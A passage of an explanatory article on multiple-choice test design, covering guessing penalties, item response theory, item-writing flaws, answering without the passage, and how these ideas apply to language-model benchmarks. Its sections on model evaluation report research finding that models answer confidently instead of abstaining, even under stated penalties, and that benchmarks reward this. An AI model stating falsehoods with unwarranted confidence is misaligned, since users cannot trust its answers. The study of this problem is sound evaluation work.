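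In a Spanish microeconomics exam taken by more than 500 students, *Gender Differences in Academic Performance* found that women outscored men on both parts, and by more on the part with penalties. Risk aversion affected which questions students answered but not their overall scores. In Turkey, *Gender differences in leaving questions blank on high-stakes standardized tests* found that women on the quantitative track skipped more questions in mathematics but fewer in literature. A mathematics test is not supposed to measure willingness to guess, and the difference between men and women in that willingness seems to vary with the subject rather than being fixed.

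The SAT used the formula for decades, deducting a quarter of a point for each wrong answer to a five-option item. In March 2016 the College Board dropped the penalty and reduced the options to four. It said that the new scoring was simpler and more transparent, and that students should give their best answer to every question. Students who leave blanks still lose marks, since a random guess would earn a quarter of a point on average. But the best strategy is now to answer every question, which is much easier to explain than when a guess is worth the risk.

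### A model with a floor

Item response theory offers a way to allow for guessing without penalising anyone. It uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate the ability of each test taker and the properties of each item. In the three-parameter model, which the statistician Allan Birnbaum published in 1968, the probability of a correct answer is

P = c + (1 − c)/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the test taker's ability, and the other three symbols describe the item. Its difficulty, b, is on the same scale as θ. The discrimination, a, sets how steeply the probability of a correct answer rises around b. The lower asymptote, c, is the value that probability approaches as ability gets very low. On an item with c = 0.25, someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a probability of 0.25 + 0.75/2 = 0.625, halfway between c and 1.

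The floor, c, keeps a lucky answer from raising the ability estimate too much. Suppose a weak test taker (θ = −2) and a strong one (θ = 2) both attempt a hard item (b = 2, a = 1). If c were 0, the strong test taker would be about 28 times as likely to get it right, so a right answer would be strong evidence of ability. With c = 0.25, the strong test taker is only 2.4 times as likely to get it right, so a right answer raises the ability estimate much less.

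Developers estimate c from the results of weak test takers, so it need not equal 1/k. Attractive distractors can lower it below 1/k, and clues in the options can raise it above. But each item has one c for all test takers, so the model uses the same floor for everyone, regardless of how willing they are to guess or how well they spot clues. The model also can't be used to identify which right answers were guesses.

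It also cannot recover the information lost to guessing. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Efficiency*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, gives the information in one answer as P(1 − P), where P is the probability of a correct answer, for the simplest item response model, which has no floor for guessing. The maximum is 0.25, when ability equals difficulty. At the same point, a floor of c = 0.25 reduces the information to 0.15, so the developer needs five items to get as much information as three would give without guessing.

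### Eliminating options and stating confidence

In 1956 the psychologist Clyde Coombs and colleagues proposed another approach, in which test takers mark every option they believe is wrong. In the version that *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) describes, each distractor eliminated from a four-option item adds 1/3 of a point, and eliminating the key subtracts 1 point. Someone who can rule out two options gets 2/3 of a point without guessing. Crossing out one of the remaining two at random would lose 1/3 of a point on average, so it is best to stop there. Under the usual correction, guessing between those two options would raise the expected score.

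In confidence-based marking, the test taker chooses one answer and states low, medium or high confidence in it. A correct answer earns 1, 2 or 3 points respectively, and a wrong one loses 0, 2 or 6. If p is the probability of being right, the expected scores are p, 4p − 2 and 9p − 6. High confidence therefore gives the highest expected score when p exceeds 0.8, medium when p is between 2/3 and 0.8, and low when p is below 2/3.

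The table gives the average result on a four-option item for someone who always answers and makes the best use of what they know.

| What the test taker can do | Right answers only | Corrected for guessing | Elimination | Confidence (maximum 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule out nothing | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Rule out one option | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Rule out two options | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
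| Identify the key | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Elimination gives the most credit for partial knowledge, but it may not change what the test measures. In *On the equivalence of constructed-response and multiple-choice tests*, Traub and Fisher (1977) gave 199 eighth-graders mathematical and verbal items in several formats. They found no evidence in either subject that Coombs's elimination format measured a different ability from ordinary multiple choice.

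Confidence marking brings in another skill, because test takers have to judge how likely they are to be right. PsyPost's *Updating the multiple-choice test reveals a hidden cognitive advantage in women* describes a puzzle test in which people could spread tokens over the options according to their confidence, and women outscored men. The researchers considered this kind of risk assessment part of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. In a test meant only to measure whether pupils can add fractions, differences in this skill would distort the scores.

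### How many options

Research on human test takers mostly supports using fewer answer options, even though adding options is the most obvious way to make guessing harder. *Three Options Are Optimal for Multiple-Choice Items* (Rodriguez, 2005) combined 80 years of research from 27 published articles. Reducing four or five options to three had little or no average effect on an item's difficulty, on how well it separated strong from weak test takers, or on the reliability of scores.

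This is surprising, because going from four options to three raises a blind guesser's chance of getting at least half of 20 items right from 1.4 to about 9 percent. The likely explanation is that few people choose the extra options. *How Many Options is Enough for a Multiple-Choice Test Item?* examined three testing programmes and found that items rarely had more than three useful options. If hardly anybody picks the fourth, most people who don't know the answer are already guessing among three. Shorter items also take less time to read, so a test can include more of them and cover more of the subject. If reading time depends only on the number of options, 27 three-option items take about as long as 20 four-option ones, and a blind guesser's chance of getting more than half of them right is under 4 percent.

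Language models don't run out of time or patience the way people do, so tests for them can offer more options. MMLU-Pro, the 2024 successor to MMLU, gives most items ten. Its developers used GPT-4 Turbo to write the extra distractors, and experts reviewed the items. The expected score from blind guessing fell from 25 to 10 percent. The developers also removed easy and faulty items and added harder ones that require more reasoning. Models scored 16 to 33 percentage points lower than on MMLU.

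Fewer lucky guesses can't account for the whole drop. A model that knows a share K of the answers and guesses the rest loses (1 − K) × 15 points when the number of options goes from four to ten, which is at most 15 points, even if it knows nothing. The rest of the drop must come from harder questions or from distractors that misled models with partial knowledge, and the overall drop can't show how much each contributed.

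By 2026, guessing barely affected the strongest models' scores on the mathematics items. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) found that GPT-5 answered 98.3 percent of 1,118 of these items correctly. Correcting for guessing would lower that score by only 0.2 percentage points.

### Models that have to choose

When an evaluator compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D, the model, like a pupil who has to answer every question, can't leave an item blank. A model that gives A a probability of 0.051 and the other letters 0.050 each gets the same mark as one that gives A a probability near 1. A model's guesses may not be random, though. A model with a weak bias toward B might choose B on every item it can't answer, and would then score 25 percent on those items only if B were correct on a quarter of them.

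Models that write their answers could say "I don't know", but most benchmarks discourage it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) examined ten widely used evaluations and found that nine, including MMLU-Pro, gave no credit for abstaining. On a test of 100 four-option questions, a model that knows 60 answers scores 60 if it abstains on the rest and 70 on average if it guesses. The paper argued that because developers choose between models partly by such scores, benchmarks encourage them to build models that state falsehoods confidently.

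In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the same researchers proposed stating the scoring rule in the prompt as a remedy. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and abstaining earns 0, answering raises the expected score only when the probability of being right exceeds t = L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3 points, the threshold is 75 percent. The ordinary correction for four-option items has L = 1/3, so its threshold is 25 percent, the same as chance. The correction removes the expected gain from blind guessing but doesn't reward caution.

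Four leading models were tested on 4,326 short factual questions without options, at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer. The models abstained more often as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four still scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that models adjusted even less. Penalties as high as 100 barely changed how often they abstained. The researchers then overrode the models' decisions, keeping an answer only if the model's stated confidence was above the threshold. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score from −0.54 to −0.09 at penalties of 10 or more. All ten models improved, but none reached zero, the score for always abstaining, so their stated confidence was useful mainly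 for deciding when not to answer.

When models abstain, they may be reacting to the wording of the prompt rather than the stakes. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models on short factual questions. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20 to 91 percent. With that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one point. The models barely responded to the threshold even when the prompt included the probability that their answer was correct, so poor knowledge of their own limits can't be the whole explanation.

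Kim and Jung saw a similar pattern with multiple choice. They removed the correct option from MMLU-Pro mathematics items, so that abstaining was the only sensible response. On items it had consistently solved before, GPT-5-mini still chose a wrong option 23.5 percent of the time when the prompt only stated the penalty for a wrong answer, and 12.8 percent when the prompt also told it to abstain if no option was valid. Changing the penalty from 0.5 to 2 points made almost no difference. This is limited evidence of indifference to risk, because a correct answer was worth 4 points and the confidence needed to justify answering only rose from 11 to 33 percent. A model that had worked out the answer and saw that it was missing should have abstained in every case.

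Alternative scoring rules can still show something about models, though not always about their knowledge. *Check The Scoreboard* applied several of them to 31 models. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the ranking under a penalty for wrong answers correlated 0.94 with the ordinary ranking, about the same as when only the prompt was reworded (0.93). Under elimination scoring, the correlation was 0.80. Llama 3.1 70B picked the right answer on 88.5 percent of the items but earned only 14 percent of the available elimination marks. The paper attributes such results to a reluctance to rule options out, but models may also have trouble with an unusual instruction. Neither explanation has much to do with knowledge of science.

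Training may work better than prompting. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trained models with a score of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty for an error. The models learned to abstain, and larger penalties made them more cautious. Models trained for one fixed penalty did better than a single model trained to adjust to different ones, so a model could learn to abstain without learning to weigh the stakes. In later experiments with smaller models, *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) found no clear benefit from this kind of training. Filtering answers by a calibrated confidence score helped on one set of questions, but on another it was no better than always abstaining.

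## Clues in the options and how good options are written

Test-wiseness is the ability to use features of a test to gain marks without the knowledge tested. For example, a pupil who sees that "improper fraction" is the only option that fits after "an" can get the point without knowing the answer or relying on luck. The correction for guessing can't remove that point, because it only takes marks off for wrong answers.

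Millman, Bishop and Ebel divided test-wiseness into two parts in a 1965 outline, which Nguyen (2003) reprints in *Constructing a New Theoretical Framework for Test Wiseness*. One part helps on any test and includes managing time, reading the instructions, guessing whenever it could raise the score, and reasoning from the options. If two options imply each other, for example, neither can be the only correct answer. The other part depends on who wrote the test. A test-wise person notices if the writer tends to make the correct answer longer than the others, qualify it more carefully or put it in the middle.

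Only some test-taking skills damage validity. A pupil who spends ten minutes on one item and never reaches the last five scores too low for what she knows, so teaching her to pace herself makes her score more accurate. Ruling out an option because she knows it is false takes some knowledge of the subject, unlike choosing the longest option.

Some popular advice involves hardly any skill. A 1996 checklist of strategies, which Nguyen also reprints, includes guessing B, guessing C and, if all else fails, choosing D. Each of these helps only if the test writer puts the correct answer in that position more often than chance would.

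*Assessing the Test-Wiseness of health science students* (1985) describes an attempt to measure how well students use clues in test items. Thirty-nine entering medical students took two 24-item tests built around six kinds of clue and averaged about 65 percent on each. Scores on the two tests correlated 0.68, so some students were consistently better at using the clues than others. On a medical examination with similar clues, this difference would add reliable variance unrelated to medical knowledge.

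### Repairing a flawed item

This invented item contains several clues at once:

The Moon's phases result from an
(A) shadow that Earth always casts on the Moon
(B) area of shade from Earth
(C) orbit around Earth, during which we usually see a changing share of the Moon's sunlit half
(D) cloud cover that never clears

Someone who knows no astronomy can answer the question. The word "an" fits only B and C. A and B mean much the same thing, so neither can be the single correct answer, which leaves C. Length and wording also point to C, which is by far the longest option and contains the cautious word "usually". A and D contain "always" and "never", which often make a statement false.

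The repair starts with the stem. "What changes over a month to give the Moon its phases?" is a complete question, so a pupil can think of an answer before reading the options, and the clue in "an" disappears. The writer then deletes "always", "never" and "usually", and merges A and B into one option about Earth's shadow. Hardly anyone would choose the clouds, so the writer replaces them with a mistake that pupils might really make, namely that the Sun lights up more of the Moon at some times than at others. (It always lights up half, except during an eclipse.) Finally, the writer gives the options the same grammar and about the same length:

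What changes over a month to give the Moon its phases?
(A) How much of the Moon Earth's shadow covers
(B) How much of the Moon the Sun lights up
(C) How much of the Moon's lit half faces Earth

The options still contain a clue, because C shares "Earth" with A and "lit" with B. Writers often make distractors by changing one part of the key, so test-wise people look for the option that has the most in common with the others. Rewording C as "How much of the Moon's bright side we see" removes most of the overlap.

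### What flawed items do to scores

Clues make items too easy, but other flaws make them harder by confusing people. In *The Effects of Violating Standard Item Writing Principles on Tests and Students*, Downing (2005) studied 219 items from four medical school examinations. Three judges, who didn't know how students had performed, found that 100 of the items broke at least one standard item-writing rule. The most common faults were stems without a clear question, such as "It is correct that:", and negative stems, such as one about what will not occur after a patient takes a certain drug.

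Experts had set a passing standard for each item in advance, so Downing could work out who would have passed if the test had included only the flawed items or only the others.

| Examination | Items: unflawed, flawed | Average correct: unflawed, flawed | Pass rate: unflawed, flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45, 27 | 75%, 71% | 94%, 89% |
| B | 14, 26 | 81%, 74% | 94%, 92% |
| C | 26, 28 | 73%, 58% | 85%, 50% |
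| D | 34, 19 | 69%, 69% | 72%, 73% |

In 102 of 749 results, the student passed on the unflawed items but failed on the flawed ones, while in 30 the reverse happened. Downing concluded that as many as 10 to 15 percent of the students tested might have wrongly failed because of flawed items. In a smaller 2002 study, he had also found that flawed items were harder.

The figures support a weaker claim. Students passed or failed on the whole examination, not on the flawed items alone, and 637 of the 749 results were passes. If only the unflawed items had counted, there would have been 646 passes, a net gain of nine. Scoring students on the unflawed items alone gave 72 more passes than scoring them on the flawed items alone, but 62 of those came from Examination C. The study wasn't an experiment, as Downing acknowledged, so the flawed items in C may simply have covered harder material.

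Downing also estimated how much of the variance in scores came from the flaws. If both groups of items measured the same thing, scores on them would correlate perfectly once he allowed for their unreliability. In C, the adjusted correlation was 0.77, so he attributed 1 − 0.77², or 41 percent, of the variance to flaws. The figure for D was zero, and the median was 20 percent. Differences in subject matter would also lower the correlation, so these estimates are probably too high. The flaws had little effect on reliability, so the usual statistics would not have revealed them.

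Measurement Research Associates found a larger difference in a simulation based on real data. In it, 71 percent of candidates passed on the unflawed items, 37 percent on the flawed ones and 52 percent on the whole test. But the simulation applied the same arbitrary pass mark of 65 percent to all three, so more people would have failed on any harder group of items, flawed or not.

An experiment can separate the flaw from the subject matter. Pham, Besanko and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the impact of specific types of item-writing flaws on student performance*, wrote 100 pairs of items that covered the same content, with and without one of ten flaws. They gave these to 263 medical students, each of whom saw the flawed version of half the pairs. Five flaws had a significant effect on the average percentage correct:

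| Flaw | With the flaw | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| The key is the longest option | 66 | 62 |
| A term named after a person gives a clue | 71 | 63 |
| Implausible distractors | 51 | 47 |
| Negative stem | 61 | 50 |
| The main idea is in the options, not the stem | 51 | 64 |

The researchers had expected negative stems to make items harder, but they did not. They suggested that when the task is to find the false statement, writers often make it too obviously false. Surprisingly, scores were also no higher on items in which two options formed a pair, such as "expired concentrations of oxygen" and "expired concentrations of carbon dioxide", even though a test-wise person should suspect that one of the two is the key. Perhaps the other option in the pair was a tempting mistake.

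These effects almost cancelled out, and students averaged less than one percentage point more on flawed items than on the others. A count of flaws can therefore show no relation to difficulty even when particular flaws affect it. *The Cognitive Cost of Poor Item Design* (Moore, 2026) distinguished flaws that give clues, flaws that confuse, and flaws that change the structure of the task. The study covered 1,230 items from the United States medical licensing examination, a Chinese mathematics platform for schoolchildren, and a university database course. People took 14 to 29 percent longer on items with confusing flaws, while the other two kinds had no significant effect on time.

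Longer times didn't clearly mean lower scores. In the medical and mathematics items, confusing flaws had no significant overall relation to difficulty, and only 30 of the 653 medical items contained one. On a test with a tight time limit, though, a confusing item could lower someone's score on later items too. Clues were more common in the licensing examination, where an automatic checker found a possible one in 30 percent of the items, even though the writers' guidelines warn against them.

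### Where the rules come from

Downing's judges applied 31 rules that Downing, Thomas Haladyna and Michael Rodriguez had published in 2002. The three had compared the advice in 27 textbooks on testing with 27 studies and reviews of research published since 1990. Their rules cover the content, format and style of items, and how to write stems and options.

Researchers have tested only some of these rules. According to Downing, studies generally found that unfocused stems and combined options such as "A and C only" were harmful. Results on negative stems, "all of the above" and "none of the above" were mixed, though the usual advice is still to avoid them. "All of the above" also has a logical weakness, since anyone who recognises two correct options can infer that it is the key.

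Other rules, such as avoiding trivial content, rest mainly on agreement among textbook authors. An item with two right answers is obviously faulty, but agreement doesn't establish how much each fault matters. For example, one rule is to put numerical options in order, but Pham and colleagues expected no effect from breaking it and found none.

Many teachers break the rules. Rush, Rankin and White (2016), in *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty*, found that only 29 percent of 1,925 examination items had no flaws. The longest option was correct in 21 percent of the multiple-choice items. With four options of different lengths, the longest would be correct 25 percent of the time by chance, so length isn't necessarily a useful clue here. In another set of examinations, 56 percent of the items had flaws. *Do item-writing flaws reduce examinations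 psychometric quality?* attributed the harm to the examinations' psychometric quality mainly to negative stems and "none of the above".

Reviewing test items seems to improve them. *Identification of technical item flaws leads to improvement of the quality* describes an assessment committee that checked 4,550 items over three years. The share of items with flaws fell from 67 percent in 2009 to 21 percent in 2011, and the share with clues that test-wise students could use fell from 21 to 7 percent.

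### Distractors that reveal thinking

A distractor can also show what a person misunderstands. David Hestenes and two colleagues published the Force Concept Inventory in 1992 to test whether students understand Newton's account of force and motion. They based its wrong answers on beliefs that students had expressed in their own words. For example, many students believe that when a heavy truck hits a small car, the truck exerts more force on the car than the car exerts on the truck. The forces are equal, but the test offers the students' belief as an option. Students who hold such beliefs can score below the 20 percent expected from guessing among the five options.

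Physicists disagree about what the total score on the Force Concept Inventory measures. In 1995 Douglas Huffman and Patricia Heller found that students' answers did not group together by the designers' list of concepts. They concluded that the test might measure separate bits of knowledge rather than one concept of force. Hestenes and Ibrahim Halloun replied that students who have not yet acquired the concept can't be expected to answer consistently. If they are right, a high score is good evidence of Newtonian thinking, because the student has rejected many tempting wrong answers, but a middling score could come from very different mixtures of ideas.

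Some items also work differently for men and women. *Gender Fairness within the Force Concept Inventory* (2017) looked for items that were extremely easy or hard, or that hardly separated strong students from weak ones. Analysing men and women together hid many of the items that were problematic for women. In one sample tested after teaching, the men's problem items were all very easy, with more than 80 percent of men answering correctly, but two of the women's were very hard, with fewer than 20 percent of women answering correctly. A distractor that reveals how one group thinks may therefore be less informative about another.

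Tempting distractors can also hinder learning. Hutson, Schmauder and colleagues (2026) warn in *Framework for Use of Multiple-Choice Questions* that choosing a wrong answer can reinforce a misconception, particularly if the student gets no feedback.

Ordered multiple choice, which Derek Briggs and colleagues introduced in 2006, gives credit for partial understanding. The designer first describes the levels through which understanding usually develops, then writes options to match them. An item on fractions might look like this:

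Which is larger, 2/3 or 2/5, and why?
(A) 2/5, because 5 is larger than 3
(B) 2/3, because a smaller bottom number means a larger fraction
(C) 2/3, because there are two of each and thirds are larger

A pupil who chooses A treats the bottom numbers as whole numbers and gets no points. B earns one point. Its rule gives the right answer here, but would also make 1/3 larger than 4/5. C earns two points for an explanation based on the size of the parts. Ordinary scoring would mark both A and B wrong, and if the item offered only the two fractions, pupils who reasoned as in B or C would get the same score.

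The points are meaningful only if the options match real levels of understanding. If pupils often choose A on one item and C on the next, the total may be a poor measure of how far their understanding has developed. A test-wise pupil might also choose C because it sounds the most sophisticated.

### Checking the thinking behind an answer

Evidence-centred design, which Robert Mislevy and colleagues developed at the Educational Testing Service, is a way to plan for these problems before writing any items. The designer starts with a claim about the test taker, such as "understands why the Moon has phases", and decides what behaviour would be evidence for it. For example, a pupil who understands should be able to connect the Moon's position with how much of its bright side we see. The designer then writes a task that calls for this behaviour and decides how to score it.

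Even careful writers can miss an easier way to the answer. Hutson and colleagues give a sample item meant to make students apply the theory of classical conditioning to a new case. In the item, a student still feels anxious near dogs years after being bitten, and test-takers must choose the component of the theory that best explains this "anxiety response". The options are an unconditioned stimulus, a conditioned stimulus, an unconditioned response and a conditioned response. Someone who knows nothing about conditioning can rule out both stimuli by matching the word "response".

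Think-aloud interviews can reveal this. Suppose 20 pupils explain their thinking as they answer the repaired Moon item. Of the 12 who choose the key, nine describe how the bright side comes into view, but three say they chose C because it mentions something bright. Of the eight who choose a distractor, six hold the misconception it describes, while two understand the phases but misread the option. The item therefore gives the wrong result for five of the 20 pupils. The designer can reword the options and interview more pupils.

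Such interviews are slow, so designers can usually hold only a few, and explaining an answer may change how a person reaches it. Response times are available for everyone who takes a computer-based test. They can show that an item slows people down, as in Moore's study, but not what those people were thinking.

### Item-writing rules applied to benchmarks

Developers of language-model benchmarks often skip these checks. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) reviewed 39 papers that introduced multiple-choice benchmarks and found that 23 percent reported no quality control. They built a tool that uses language models to check items against 19 rules from an earlier study of nursing examinations. The rules cover the clues in the Moon item and faults such as unclear wording, implausible distractors and more than one correct answer. The tool also checks whether an item appears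 online and whether models can exploit clues in its options when the question is hidden.

An item that breaks two or more of the rules counts as unacceptable. *An Automatic Question Usability Evaluation Toolkit* (Moore et al., 2024) also used this standard. It is crude because two minor faults, such as unordered numbers and a negative stem, make an item unacceptable, while a second correct answer on its own does not.

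Graduate researchers in computer science made 3,419 judgments about benchmark items to check the tool's judgments on writing. A second person repeated 50 of these for each rule and agreed at least 85 percent of the time. The best single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with the human judgments 82 percent of the time, but a program that never reported a flaw would have agreed 74 percent of the time.

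Cohen's kappa corrects for such chance agreement, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Gemini's kappa was 0.53 on benchmark items and 0.33 on items from university courses. The finished tool uses whichever model did best on each rule. But the researchers chose these models using the same human judgments, so the tool may do somewhat worse on new items.

Balepur and colleagues applied the tool to 12 benchmarks, with up to 1,000 items from each. In seven, more than 90 percent of the items broke at least two rules. Benchmarks made from student examinations had far fewer writing flaws than those written by crowdworkers or generated automatically. HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a passage, was the worst. Every item broke at least two rules, but the rubric penalises incomplete sentences in the stem, so the format accounts for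 some of these violations.

Ten models averaged 75 percent on items that broke two or more rules and 83 percent on the rest. On MMLU, they averaged 77 and 83 percent. As in Downing's study, the flawed items may have differed in content too, so the gap doesn't show how much the flaws lowered scores.

Removing the flawed items also changed the ranking. GPT-5 had been first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 second and Gemini 2.5 Pro third. Afterwards, Gemini came first, GPT-5 second and Claude fourth. When the researchers removed the same number of items at random, Gemini rose only to second and Claude fell only to third, so the flaws seem to account for part of the change. The leading models were close together, though, and Gemini's new lead over GPT-5 was only 0.3 percentage points.

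Balepur and colleagues argued that a developer who wants to test how a model handles unclear questions should add unclear wording deliberately and report those results separately. Otherwise a low score could mean either that the model lacks the knowledge or that it misread the question. They were responding to people who defend flawed items because real users write unclear questions too.

### Items written by language models

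Language models can write distractors quickly, but not always well. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra distractors in MMLU-Pro. According to BenchMarker, the share of items with implausible distractors rose from 7 percent in MMLU to 17 percent in MMLU-Pro, and the share with more than one correct answer rose from 10 to 22 percent. In one item about how an element's atomic number changes, the key is "zero", and the distractor "does not change" is also correct. Part of the drop in scores from MMLU to MMLU-Pro may therefore come from models choosing correct answers that were marked wrong.

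Models have had limited success repairing the kinds of mistakes they make themselves. Balepur and colleagues gave three models items from the benchmark TruthfulQA to repair, with a list of the flaws in each. The share of items with two or more flaws fell from 97 percent to between 64 and 68 percent. But the models introduced a new flaw into more than half of the items, and at most a third had no flaws afterward.

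Human supervision may help, depending on who provides it. Experts worked with language models to write SuperGPQA, which had the fewest writing flaws of any benchmark in the study that didn't come from student examinations. But in a 2026 study by Menze, Radović and Seidel, cited in *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026), AI assistance increased the number of flaws in teachers' questions. The researchers attributed this to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestions too readily.

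Expert approval doesn't guarantee that an item will work well in practice. *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty* (2026) notes that students sometimes score lower on machine-written items even when experts have reviewed those items favourably. The items may be harder than they look or contain faults the experts missed.

*LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) compared language models' judgments of reading comprehension items with results from human test takers. The models had trouble telling which items separate stronger readers from weaker ones, so developers still need to try new items out on people before relying on the scores.

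## Answering without the passage or the question

With a checklist like BenchMarker's, researchers can find only the kinds of clue on the list. To find others, they can remove a part of the item that test-takers should need and count how many answers are still correct. In a reading test, they remove the passage. In a knowledge test, they can remove the question and leave only the options. Options-only accuracy is the share of items that a person or a model then answers correctly. It would be about 25 percent on four-option items if the options contained no clues.

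### The SAT without its passages

The best-known experiments of this kind with people used the reading questions of the SAT. On the test, students read a passage and answered several questions about it, each with five options, so blind guessing would earn 20 percent. Researchers had known since the early 1970s that people could often answer reading questions without the passage. Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues (1990), in *Answering reading comprehension items without passages on the SAT*, tested this on the SAT in two experiments with 197 college students, who scored well above chance without the passages.

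Two other results cast more doubt on the test's validity. Students who did better without the passages also tended to have higher verbal SAT scores, and questions that were hard without the passage tended to be hard for ordinary test takers who had it. These correlations suggested that whatever helped students without the passages also affected their real scores. It could therefore affect how students ranked, which would not happen if every student gained the same few points. Katz and colleagues concluded that the reading questions measured, to a substantial degree, something other than reading comprehension.

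At the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which developed the SAT for the College Board, Powers and Wilson (1993), in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, asked how students managed it. They gave questions like those planned for the revised SAT of 1994, without the passages, to verbally able students in eight secondary schools, and then had them fill in a questionnaire about their strategies. Students most often reported choosing answers that were consistent with the other questions, and working out the theme of the missing passage from all the questions and options together. These strategies were also the most likely to lead to the right answer. Two invented questions, shortened to three options each, show how this works:

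1. What is the author's main point?
(A) Bats are more intelligent than most birds
(B) Fruit growers benefit from having bats nearby
(C) Caves are dangerous places to explore

2. Why did the orchard owners put up boxes for bats?
(A) To keep the bats out of their houses
(B) To reduce the number of moths in their trees
(C) To attract tourists

The second question implies that orchard owners wanted bats around, which points to B in the first. That answer then suggests that the bats helped the fruit, which points to B in the second. A student can answer both without the passage, but needs to read the questions closely, see what they have in common and know that bats eat insects.

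Viadero (1994), in *Testing Column*, reported that researchers compared 350 high school juniors who answered without the passages with 10,000 other students who had taken the new test with the passages in trials. The juniors did better than chance but worse than the others, and on some questions the share of correct answers differed by as much as 21 percentage points. This may understate how much the passages helped, because these verbally able juniors might have outscored the larger group if they had read the passages too. Half of the juniors said that skipping the passages might help if time was short, but most advised reading them.

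In *Performance by Gender on an Unconventional Verbal Reasoning Task*, Powers (1995) reanalysed the data and found that male and female students performed similarly and used much the same strategies. The title fairly describes answering without the passage as verbal reasoning.

### The argument over what the reading test measured

Freedle and Kostin (1994), in *Can Multiple-Choice Reading Tests Be Construct-Valid?*, answered Katz and colleagues with evidence from tests taken with the passages. They reasoned that if students mostly ignored the passages, the features of a passage should have little to do with how hard its questions are. They described reading questions from the SAT and other entrance examinations with 65 variables, 46 about the passage and 19 about the question. They then used stepwise regression, which adds variables one at a time according to how well they predict, to find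 the best predictors of difficulty. Passage variables explained a large part of the differences in difficulty, sometimes more than half, and question variables explained little.

An earlier study, from 1981, had found the opposite, that the plausibility of the wrong options predicted difficulty best. According to Sorrells and Britton (1997), in *An Improved Measure Of Reading Skill*, Freedle and Kostin's analysis added variables for the overlap between passage and question, such as words that an option shares with the text. Seven of the eight significant variables described the passage or this overlap.

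Regression is weak evidence about what students do, though. A passage on a difficult subject usually comes with questions about that subject, in similarly difficult words, so features of the passage could predict how hard the questions are even for people who never saw it. A stepwise procedure with 65 variables to choose from is also likely to pick up some chance patterns.

In their reply, *The SAT Reading Task in Question*, Katz and Lautenschlager (1995) stood by the high correlation between scores with and without the passages. Their work also suggested that the options themselves gave clues to the answer. According to Sorrells and Britton, students without the passage preferred the correct option to the wrong ones on more than 60 percent of the items. If all five options had been equally plausible on their own, students would have preferred the correct one on only about 20 percent.

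Freedle and Kostin (1996), in *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test*, then used the same kind of correlation to defend the test. They showed that people without the passage get a larger share of questions right when they see more questions about it together, because they can combine information from the questions. The correlation between an item's difficulty with and without the passage also rises. Freedle and Kostin's explanation was that readers search for a coherent theme whether they have the passage or only fragments of it, so both sets of scores depend on the same reading skill. They concluded that the SAT reading test was probably valid.

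The 1994 revision of the SAT did not make the passages much more necessary for answering the questions. *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I* (1999) used two parallel forms of the new test, with and without the passages. Scores without the passages were again much better than chance and correlated strongly with verbal SAT scores. The study classed more than 60 percent of the items as flawed.

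Results like these show what students can do without a passage, which is not necessarily what they do when they have one. Suppose 80 percent of students answer a question correctly with the passage, and 50 percent of a similar group do so without it. Then at least 30 percent of students needed the passage. The others who got it right may have worked from the question and options, or they may have found the answer in the passage. The correlation doesn't show which they did either. Good readers are probably also good at piecing together a theme from questions, so the two scores would correlate even if nobody used that strategy in the real test.

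Freedle and Kostin had said that it would be more conclusive to show that high scorers come away with a coherent picture of the text. To test this, Sorrells and Britton had 347 Air Force recruits read 16 passages, eight of them from the SAT. The recruits answered the multiple-choice questions and also took a new test of how they related the ideas in each passage, which the researchers scored by comparison with two experts who had read it. The two tests measured very similar things, although the new one better predicted the recruits' grades in technical school. This agreement is convergent evidence from a quite different format, but knowing the subject beforehand helps with both tests and could account for some of the agreement.

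Students can no longer combine clues from several questions about the same SAT passage, as they did in the 1990s. The College Board's *Are Shorter SAT Reading Passages Easier?* reports that the test has used shorter passages since it became fully digital in 2024, and the College Board's *Do Changes in SAT Reading Passage Length Change Student Performance?* says that each passage comes with a single question. Students can still look for the most plausible option. That may already have been the larger problem, since Katz's group found clues from other questions or options in only about a quarter of SAT items.

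Test designers can easily try their questions without the passage before anyone relies on them. *PoTeC*, a collection of eye-movement recordings from people reading German science texts, tested its comprehension questions on people who had not read the texts. The trial included biology and physics graduates as well as people with neither degree, to tell apart the questions that experts could answer from prior knowledge and those that anyone could guess.

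### Language models without the passage

Researchers can repeat the SAT experiment on a model as often as they like, removing different parts of the item each time. *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension* (2022) did this with systems trained on three sets of reading questions. RACE++ comes from English examinations for Chinese school and college students, COSMOSQA asks about everyday events, and ReClor contains logical reasoning questions from admission tests for graduate and law schools. Every question has four options, so random guessing would get about 25 percent right. The table shows the percentage of questions a system answered correctly when trained and tested on the same set.

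| What the system saw | RACE++ | COSMOSQA | ReClor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options only | 41.8 | 57.4 | 49.0 |
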